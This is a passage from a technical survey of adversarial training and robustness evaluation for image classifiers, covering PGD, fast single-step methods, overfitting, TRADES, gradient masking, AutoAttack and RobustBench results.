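Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and S for the set of changes that the threat model allows. The paper calls this a saddle point problem, although a saddle point may not exist. If ρ(θ) is close to zero, no attack within the budget can succeed often, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. But this holds only if ρ(θ) is computed with the true maximum loss for each input, and training uses the highest loss its attack finds, which may be lower.

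The usual training loop has four steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. With the weights fixed, run PGD from a random start to find a damaging change δ for each image.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights, treating δ as a constant.
4. Move the weights one step down this gradient and discard δ.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2 levels each, within a budget of 8 levels. They used only one random start per image in each pass through the data, because the next pass would use a new one.

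### Danskin's theorem

Step 3 ignores the fact that the worst δ depends on the weights. Once the weights move, a different change may be the worst one, so it isn't obvious that this step lowers the maximum. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which it does. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one altered image and φ(θ) for its maximum over δ. Suppose S is closed and bounded, and the gradient of g in θ exists and is continuous in both θ and δ. The slope of φ in any direction h is then

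$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta^*(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta),$$

where Δ\*(θ) is the set of all maximizers. If there is only one maximizer, δ\*, the gradient of φ is simply the gradient of g at δ\*. A small move away from the best δ cannot raise g to first order, so only the direct effect of the weights counts.

A linear logistic model makes this easy to check. Let y be 1 or −1, and let the margin m = y(w·x + b) be positive when the model is right. The ordinary loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). A change within an ℓ∞ budget can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the inner maximum has an exact formula:

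$$\varphi(w) = \log\!\big(1 + \exp(-(m - \varepsilon\|w\|_1))\big).$$

Differentiating this formula gives −s(yx − ε sign(w)), with s = 1/(1 + exp(m − ε‖w‖₁)). We can also apply the theorem by holding the worst change, δ\* = −εy sign(w), fixed and differentiating the ordinary loss at x + δ\*, which gives −sy(x + δ\*). The two expressions are equal because y² = 1.

In the earlier example, with w = (2, −1, 1), a margin of 0.9 and ε = 0.25, the attack lowers the margin to −0.1 and raises the loss from 0.341 to 0.744. Both ways of computing the gradient give (−0.131, −0.236, 0.079). They can disagree only if a weight is exactly zero. Changing the corresponding input entry then has no effect on the loss, so many perturbations maximize it, and ‖w‖₁ is not differentiable at that point.

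Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because ReLU units put kinks in the loss and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on a kink. When PGD finds a local maximum, they apply the theorem to a smaller set of changes on which that maximum is global. The weight update then lowers the worst loss in that smaller set, but the loss may rise elsewhere in S. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that a version of the theorem for non-smooth functions still needs an optimal δ, and that a wrong one can produce a zero gradient, which stops training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accepts that the theorem does not strictly apply and defends the method on its practical results.

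Training can also go wrong when two changes to an input tie for the highest loss. Suppose changes a and b tie at the current weights, and that nearby the loss varies as 3θ₁ + θ₂ under a and as −θ₁ + θ₂ under b. A step of size η against a's gradient, (3, 1), lowers the loss under a by 10η but raises the loss under b by 2η, so the worst-case loss rises by 2η. A step against b's gradient, (−1, 1), also raises the worst-case loss by 2η, because the loss under a rises. Lowering θ₂ alone would reduce both losses.

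Mądry and colleagues claim in their appendix that a step against the gradient at any maximizer lowers the maximum. Their proof shows only that a step along the gradient raises the maximum, which is not enough when there is more than one maximizer. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a 2023 algorithm that instead combines the gradients from several adversarial examples. In the two-change example, the best combination is a quarter of a's gradient and three quarters of b's, which gives (0, 1).

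### Why training does not circle as a GAN does

The maximizer in adversarial training starts over with each batch, unlike a GAN's discriminator, so training the model is approximately gradient descent on a single function, φ averaged over the data.

In the earlier game f(x, y) = xy, simultaneous steps spiral away from the solution. But if y must lie between −1 and 1 and is set to its best reply before every step in x, then φ(x) = |x|. Starting from x = 1 with steps of 0.1, x reaches 0 in ten steps and then stays within 0.1 of it.

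The inner problem is also smaller in adversarial training than in a GAN. It has 3,072 bounded variables for a CIFAR-10 image, while a discriminator may have millions of weights. A result like Danskin's also holds for GANs, but it assumes an optimal discriminator, which is rare in practice. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) proves that the gradient taken at an optimal discriminator equals the gradient of the maximized objective, provided both gradients exist.

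Adversarial training can also be much closer to a GAN. Instead of searching for a damaging change to each image, Haldar and Song train an attack network to produce such changes, which makes training a game between two networks.

### What the 2017 experiments found

To test how reliable the inner search is, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. But the maxima lay about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, and the changes to the image were nearly perpendicular to each other. The researchers conjectured from these results that a network robust to PGD will resist any attack that uses only gradients.

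The same result suggests that different perturbations of an input often reach nearly the same maximum loss. When they do, following the gradient at just one of them may not reduce the worst-case loss. Training evidently still made progress, because the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily.

They trained two CIFAR-10 networks, one with layers ten times as wide as the other, on unaltered images, FGSM examples or PGD examples. All the attacks in the table have a perturbation limit of ε = 8/255.

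| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Unaltered | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Mądry and colleagues argue that robustness takes more capacity than ordinary accuracy, because the model has to separate boxes around the images instead of single points. Some small networks that could learn from unaltered images gave the same answer to every input after training on PGD examples. In the table, however, extra width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points and robust accuracy by only 2.1.

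### Why training on FGSM failed

The FGSM-trained networks classified FGSM examples more accurately than unaltered images, but PGD reduced their accuracy to zero. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so its changes to an image can carry information about that label, which a network can learn to use to classify the image.

When ε is small, the loss is close to linear within the budget, so FGSM finds nearly the same changes as PGD and works reasonably well for training. When ε is large, the network can reach a low training loss either by resisting all the allowed changes or by curving the loss so that one long step lands where the loss is low. The earlier one-value loss, 4δ − 10δ², is curved in this way, so a full FGSM step overshoots its peak.

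### Getting both gradients from one pass

PGD training takes a lot of computation. With K attack steps, each batch needs K + 1 gradient computations, one per attack step and one for the weights. Seven-step PGD therefore takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that training a CIFAR-10 network with PGD took about four days on one graphics processor, and that earlier work on ImageNet had used clusters of 53 and 128 processors.

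Their "free" method uses the fact that one backward pass can deliver the gradients for both the weights and the pixels. It updates both at once:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y)),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big),$$

where τ is the learning rate and both gradients use the old θ and δ. One update is a weak attack, so the method repeats each batch m times and makes m times fewer passes through the data. The total number of weight updates stays the same. This is simultaneous gradient descent-ascent, and δ even carries over to the next batch, although that batch contains different images.

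With m = 8 repeats, the CIFAR-10 network reached 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.82% accuracy under 20-step PGD after 785 minutes of training. Seven-step PGD training took 5,418 minutes and reached 87.25% clean accuracy and 45.84% under the same attack. Fewer repeats left the training attack too weak (robust accuracy was 33.92% at m = 2), and more repeats lowered clean accuracy.

### Single-step training with a random start

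Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, doubted that a change computed for one batch could be a good starting point for another. They suspected that any nonzero starting point would work. Their method draws each entry of δ at random between −ε and ε, takes one FGSM step of size α and clips the result. It uses two gradient computations per batch.

Every method in the table trained CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255, using cyclic learning rates and lower-precision arithmetic to speed up training. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

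| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 21 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

Starting from the previous batch's change gave 42.37%, which supports their suspicion. Wong and colleagues say the single-step method is as effective as PGD training. Its result matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for a different network under a weaker test, but PGD training with the same speed-ups scored 4.6 points higher than the single-step method.

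### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD drops to about 0% within a few epochs, while accuracy under the single-step attack rises quickly, as *SORA* (2026) describes. The model has overfitted to the single-step attack, and someone who measures robustness only with that attack will think training is going well.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse in plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Between two checkpoints saved 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0, so the training attack no longer pointed toward the damaging changes.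 This alignment had begun to weaken 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. The collapse did not show up under a three-step PGD attack, which gave a robust accuracy of 86%.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) argues that a random start helps by making the total change to the input smaller, because a linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over shorter distances. A full FGSM step from zero changes every entry by exactly ε. If the start is random and the gradient's signs don't depend on it, a step of ε leaves about half the entries short of that limit, and the root-mean-square change is about 0.82ε. A step of 1.25ε, which is 10/255 here, gives 0.89ε. A step of 2ε, the setting that collapsed, pushes every entry back to the limit.

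Reaching the limit in one step causes the harm, not changes at the limit themselves. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced every entry of a PGD change to ε or −ε, PGD training still reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% without this restriction. A random start also stops being enough at larger budgets. At ε = 16/255, single-step training with a random start reached 22.24% robust accuracy, while ten-step PGD training reached 30.65%.

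*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds an early sign of distortion in individual training images. Just before the collapse, the attack *lowers* the loss on a few of them, as in the one-value example. The thesis proposes penalizing these abnormal examples, which prevented the collapse in its experiments.

Other recent explanations concern what the network has learned. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the single-step change to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a planted pattern that a model associates with a particular answer. The comparison fits the FGSM-trained networks that did better on altered images than on clean ones. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that, after the collapse,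 the network has almost completely forgotten the features that several classes share. This describes the damaged network well but doesn't show that the forgetting caused the damage.

Pan investigated why training does not recover from the collapse by measuring the network along a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along this line, while robust accuracy fell by 69–77%. The training loss therefore gives gradient descent almost no slope to follow back. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse.

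Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Combined with a stronger single-step method, this gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and none of four runs collapsed. Without the reset, two of four runs collapsed. Only one of the runs with the reset triggered it, so there is little direct evidence that it rescues a collapsing run, and Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also fails on plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts away too.

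### How well do the fast methods compare?

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty methods with the same small networks, the same schedule and no extra data. They ran each method three times and kept the checkpoint that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images. Choosing the checkpoint this way explains how plain FGSM training can score well above zero.

| Method on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Main idea | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes |
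|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step from zero | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 33 |
| FGSM-RS | Random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | Random start beyond the budget | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 32 |
| GradAlign | Penalty on gradients that differ between nearby points | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 94 |
| LIET | Less label information in the attack | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 43 |
| NuAT | Penalty on inconsistent outputs | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 49 |
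| PGD | Multi-step attack | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | Multi-step attack | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 117 |

Pan and Yao conclude that single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. They beat the version without averaged weights easily. But the paper states that the fast methods all used averaging, so the last row is the fairer comparison. There PGD training keeps a small lead on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at more than twice the cost. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET was 0.11 points ahead, which is within the variation between runs. (Pan and Yao are also among LIET's creators.)

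A method that does well on one data set can do poorly on another. NuAT, the best fast method in the table, fell to 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where LIET reached 26.64%.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can overfit even with a strong attack. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point, further training keeps lowering the robust loss on training images but raises it on test images. They call this robust overfitting. It was surprising because long training often does little harm to ordinary deep networks.

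Robust overfitting sets in gradually, unlike catastrophic overfitting, and it occurs even when the training attack works properly. The network does resist attacks on its training images, but this resistance carries over less and less to new ones.

For a CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, stopping early cut the robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%. Rice and colleagues found that the effect depends closely on the learning rate schedule, and that with early stopping the original PGD method matched the best methods of the time. Some of the apparent progress since 2017 may therefore have come from differences in when researchers stopped training. Early stopping requires a separate validation set for choosing the checkpoint, because choosing it on the test set would understate the robust error.

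Averaging the weights also helps. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it raised the score of PGD training from 44.33% to 50.49%, even though both versions kept their best checkpoint. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls both remedies partial and lists sharp loss landscapes and the memorization of non-robust examples as suspected causes.

One likely reason for robust overfitting is a shortage of data. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), robust learning can need far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even in simple models. The labels may also contribute. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training on labels with complete certainty often leads to robust overfitting, and that softer labels produced by the network itself improve robustness. The 2025 work on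 cross-class features reports the same forgetting in robust overfitting as in catastrophic overfitting, so the two failures may share a mechanism even though they develop at different speeds.

Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, targets sharp loss landscapes directly. It adds a second maximization, over small changes v to the weights:

$$\min_\theta \max_{v \in V} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

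The set V limits the size of the weight change v in each layer to a small fraction of the size of that layer's weights. After attacking the images, the method steps the weights in a direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient at that point and applies it to the original weights. Suppose the loss is 50w² around one minimum and 0.1 + w² around another, where w is the distance from the minimum. The first is better under ordinary training because its lowest loss is 0, compared with 0.1 for the second. If v can be as large as 0.1, the worst losses are 0.5 and 0.11, so the second, flatter minimum is better under this method.

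A flat training loss is no protection against catastrophic overfitting, however. In Pan's experiment, the path to the collapsed weights was flat as well.

### TRADES

TRADES, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, starts by splitting the robust error into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error R_nat is the share of inputs the model gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error R_bdy is the share it gets right but that some allowed change can push across a decision boundary. The wide PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2% under PGD, so its boundary error was 41.5%.

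Neither error has a useful gradient, because both simply count mistakes. TRADES replaces them with smooth losses:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where p_θ(x) is the list of class probabilities that the model gives for x. The ordinary loss applies only to the unaltered image, and the KL term penalizes any change in the prediction under attack. If an attack moves the probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the KL divergence is 0.226, although the answer stays the same. A larger β puts more weight on stability.

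The KL term does not use the correct label, so on a misclassified image it makes the wrong answer more stable, and only the ordinary loss trains the model toward the correct label. The attack has to start from a random point because the KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at δ = 0.

The images that seem most relevant to the boundary error may matter little for training. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and picked out the images that it classified correctly but that could be attacked successfully with a tenth of the usual budget. Reducing the training attack on these images to that tenth, or removing it, hardly changed the final robustness. The same reduction on the remaining images seriously damaged robustness. Perhaps the network could never have defended the most fragile images against the full budget, so attacking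 them harder in training did little to help.

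## How is robustness measured, and how much has been reached?

A defence can raise measured robust accuracy by making the model harder to fool, or by making the input changes that still fool it harder to find. The second effect has misled many researchers, because the usual attacks follow gradients and many defences disturb those gradients.

### Gradient masking

A model shows gradient masking when its gradients are of little use for finding adversarial examples. The FGSM-trained networks described earlier learned to mask their gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable.

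Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, and the loss rises by 3 for each unit of the rounded value. A pixel at 0.53 rounds to 0.5, as does any value very close to it, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. But adding 0.03, which a budget of 8/255 allows, gives 0.56. That rounds to 0.6 and raises the loss by 0.3.

Athalye and colleagues get past such a step by running the image through it as usual and then computing the gradient as if the step had returned its input unchanged. In the example, this gives a slope of 3 instead of 0. The gradient is slightly wrong, but it points in a useful direction. Against defences that alter the image at random, they average the gradient over many random draws. Some defences run a long optimization before classifying, which makes gradients vanish or explode. Against these, the attack searches only among images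 that the optimization would leave unchanged.

They tried these techniques on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that all claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
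| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Turns each colour value into a row of 0s and 1s | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (ImageNet) | Rebuild the image, for example from patches of clean images | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Changes the image's size and position | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Moves the image towards one that a generative model finds more probable | 46% | 9% |

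The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with a similar image from a GAN's generator before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect replacement step would leave unchanged. The actual replacement step is imprecise and spoiled many of these examples, so their attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

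Adversarial training held up: the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, in line with its published figures. The method adds no component that breaks the gradient, and its training attack uses the same gradients that a later attacker would use. However, the protection depends on the strength of the training attack. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone, because the network had trained against a weak attack designed for its discrete inputs.

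Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its own published evaluation. Examples transferred from another model lowered its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

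### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after learning exactly how the defence works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one. Most of these defences added no robustness over a baseline model.

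One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the loss jumps and its gradient is accurate only very close to that image. The original paper reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the defence was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step, which smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. As with thermometer encoding, the extra component had made adversarial training much less effective.

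Another defence was meant to detect adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly. It added random noise to each input and rejected any whose logits changed unusually. Ordinary PGD examples stand out under this test because PGD pushes the model to abnormally high confidence in the wrong class. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and kept them matched under noise. Their attack reduced the detection rate from the claimed 71.4% to 0%.

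Both attacks used well-known techniques. The difficulty was choosing the right one, and no single attack would have worked against all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

Language models may eventually weaken that conclusion. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and others in which language-model agents tried to break defences on their own. The best agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of real research implementations. A stronger model succeeded on 21% of the real implementations, and newer models may do better.

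### The four attacks in AutoAttack

If every defence needs its own attack, comparing defences is slow and depends on the tester's skill. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that needs no tuning, as a minimum test.

| Attack | How it searches | What it helps to catch |
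|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | Gradient steps whose size adjusts automatically | Robustness that depends on a badly chosen step size |
| APGD on a ratio of logits | The same, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | Logits so large that cross-entropy has no usable gradient |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that alters the answer | Nearby mistakes that loss-raising steps pass by |
| Square Attack | Tries changes and reads the scores, up to 5,000 times | Masked gradients |

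Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. With 100 steps, the first three checks come after steps 22, 41 and 57. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, APGD halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It does the same if the best loss has stopped improving at an unchanged step size. The search therefore covers the allowed set broadly at first and then concentrates on a promising region.

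The second attack replaces cross-entropy. Write z for the logits, y for the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the largest and third-largest logits. The difference of logits ratio is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

For logits of 8, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the ratio is −5/7, or about −0.71. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves both the ratio and the model's answer unchanged, but it triggers the rounding error described earlier, which wipes out the cross-entropy gradient. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and simply dividing its logits by a constant made PGD far more effective. (AutoAttack uses a version of the ratio that targets one wrong class at a time.)

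In attacks on 43 models, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. The best fixed-step version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the new ratio loss. Switching from fixed steps to APGD lowered these to 54.00% and 48.53%.

Croce and Hein then ran the full set of attacks on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 points. Even papers that tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences had overestimated the robustness of their models.

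### The RobustBench leaderboard and its limits

*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, which tests every trained model with the same attacks, test images and budget. The leaderboard also lists each model's best known robust accuracy, which differs from the AutoAttack result when another attack does better (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022).

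Such attacks exist. Talluri cites work by Guo and others on imbalanced gradients, where one term of an attack's loss has a much steeper gradient than another. They say the search then follows the steep term even when this is not the best way to cause an error. An attack that handles the terms separately was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

Talluri also cites a 2025 paper by Li and others, which found that TRADES can mask gradients at certain batch sizes, learning rates and values of β. So adversarial training can mask gradients even without an added component.

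Defences that use a diffusion model to clean an image before classifying it are also hard to evaluate, because they involve randomness and a long chain of computation. Earlier tests used flawed gradients and too few random draws. Talluri reports that Kassis and others corrected both mistakes in 2025, and that the apparent robustness then collapsed. AutoAttack has a variant for randomized models that averages over random draws, but its result still depends on a useful gradient.

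An AutoAttack score is therefore most informative for an ordinary deterministic network. Against a more elaborate model, an attack designed for that model might succeed much more often than AutoAttack does.

### From 2017 to the current record

Most of the leaderboard's history concerns CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Athalye and colleagues measured the 2017 network's accuracy as 47%, but they used a weaker test than AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues retrained a similar wide network with PGD in 2026, and its accuracy was 51.58% under 20-step PGD but 48.18% under AutoAttack. If the 2017 network's accuracy also dropped by 3.4 percentage points, it would be about 44% under AutoAttack.

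Some of the early gains came from adding more images to adversarial training, as in two 2019 papers that Croce and Hein cite. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Later work, including a 2023 paper by Wang and others, took its extra images from a generative model, which can produce as many as the training budget allows.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes how training grew from using tens of millions of generated images to a run with 300 million different ones, or 6,000 for every original image. That run processed 500 million samples and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

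They take these figures from a 2024 study by Bartoldson and others, which examined how robustness grows with computation and compared models with people. Habibi and colleagues summarize the study as showing that more computation alone is unlikely to bring current methods to human-level robustness, so further progress will need more efficient training and better architectures. This conclusion is extrapolated from a trend, so it applies only to the methods that produced the trend.

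*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest robust accuracy in the RobustBench catalogue is 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy. This result comes from MeanSparse, a 2024 method by Amini and others that suppresses small variations in a trained network's features around their mean. The average over all 98 models in this category is 53.44%. None of the 98 is more recent than 2024, which suggests that progress on this benchmark has slowed, although people may also have stopped submitting models.

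MeanSparse suppresses features, as k-winners-take-all did. A method that alters activations in this way needs to be tested with an attack designed for it as well as with AutoAttack. The similarity doesn't make MeanSparse's score wrong, and much of its robustness presumably comes from the underlying network.

In a newer paper, Habibi and colleagues report a higher number. They trained a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators, without adversarial training, and measured 76.63% under the randomized version of AutoAttack. They note that this result isn't comparable with those of the deterministic models on RobustBench, because their network starts from random internal states.

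Their other tests also show that 76.63% is too high. When they made PGD examples on a separate ResNet-50 and transferred them, accuracy fell to 70.59%. This attack never used the target's gradients but was stronger than the main white-box test, which is one of the warning signs above. Some of their other checks look better. Square Attack was weaker than the white-box attacks, and more PGD steps steadily lowered accuracy. But robust accuracy cannot be above 70.59% if a known attack already lowers it that far, so MeanSparse still holds the record.

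On ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255, half the usual budget for CIFAR-10, but the results are still lower. Bunzel's 30 models average 46.69% robust accuracy and 73.12% clean accuracy. Bunzel gives their robust accuracy as ranging from 26% to 64%, and the top figure would be the record. That figure is doubtful because the same charts also stop at 64% for CIFAR-10, although the paper's text lists a CIFAR-10 model at 75.28%.

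### How much comes from scale, and how much from method?

Gains on the leaderboard come from larger networks and more data as well as better training methods. Studies on small fixed networks make the effect of the training method easier to isolate because, as Wang and colleagues note, they conventionally use no additional data.

Gonçalves and colleagues compared add-on modules for adversarial training on ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million parameters. Their module, A3, learns to scale down a layer's activations so that an attack affects them less. An older module, CAS, suppresses whole channels.

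| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| With CAS | 50.02% | 43.40% |
| With A3, switched off for the test | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| With A3 | 58.66% | 47.28% |

A3 appears to add 9.5 points of robustness under PGD, but it adds only 3.0 under AutoAttack. Most of those 3.0 points remain when the module is switched off, so they come from training with it. Switching it on at test time adds another 7.1 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack, so at that stage the module mainly makes adversarial examples harder for PGD to find. CAS appears to improve robustness slightly under PGD but reduces it under AutoAttack.

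Combining TRADES with A3 raised ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack to 49.27%, 5 points above plain PGD training. Switching to a wide network with four times as many parameters raised the plain PGD result by 3.9 points, and adding A3 raised it further to 51.62%. The best result in Pan and Yao's benchmark of small networks was close to that, at 50.49%.

Without extra data, these networks stay near 50%, while the record is about 24 points higher. The record used much larger networks, hundreds of millions of generated images and the final modification by MeanSparse, and the published comparisons don't fully separate their effects. A better method may also help more when there is more training data. Still, recent changes to the training method have usually added a few points each when the network was kept the same, so larger networks and more data probably account for most of the rise since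 2017.

### What 75% means to an attacker

The record model correctly classifies about 9,360 of 10,000 unaltered test images. AutoAttack finds changes that make the model misclassify about 1,830 of these, leaving 7,528 still classified correctly. An attacker given a random image that the model gets right would therefore succeed about 20% of the time.

An attacker who can choose the image is in a much better position, because one success is enough. With ten randomly chosen images that the model normally gets right, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is

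$$1 - \left(\frac{0.7528}{0.936}\right)^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

With twenty images, the chance that at least one works is almost 99%. An attacker with a copy of the model can try them all on it and submit only one that works, so the owner never sees the failed attempts.

The calculation counts any wrong answer as a success, so it overstates the chances of an attacker who needs one specific wrong label. It also overstates the chances of an attacker without access to the weights. But it may overstate the model's robustness too, because a fifth attack might cause errors on some of the 7,528 images that the model classified correctly under the first four. Only a proof can rule that out, and certified accuracy measures the share of images for which the model's correct answer has such a proof.

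## Why does robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD training lowered their wide CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on these images by about 8 percentage points. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable given the data or caused by current training methods.

### How large is the cost?

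Papers on robustness usually compare a new model with earlier robust models, so readers rarely see how much less accurate it is than a standard model, which is trained without attacks. For VanillaBench, Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of the 186 robust models in four RobustBench categories with published figures for standard models. The fairest reference is a standard model with the same architecture. Bunzel found one for 90 of the robust models, used a related architecture for 94, and found no match for the other two.

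| Mean gap in clean accuracy, in points | Models | To the best standard model | To a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

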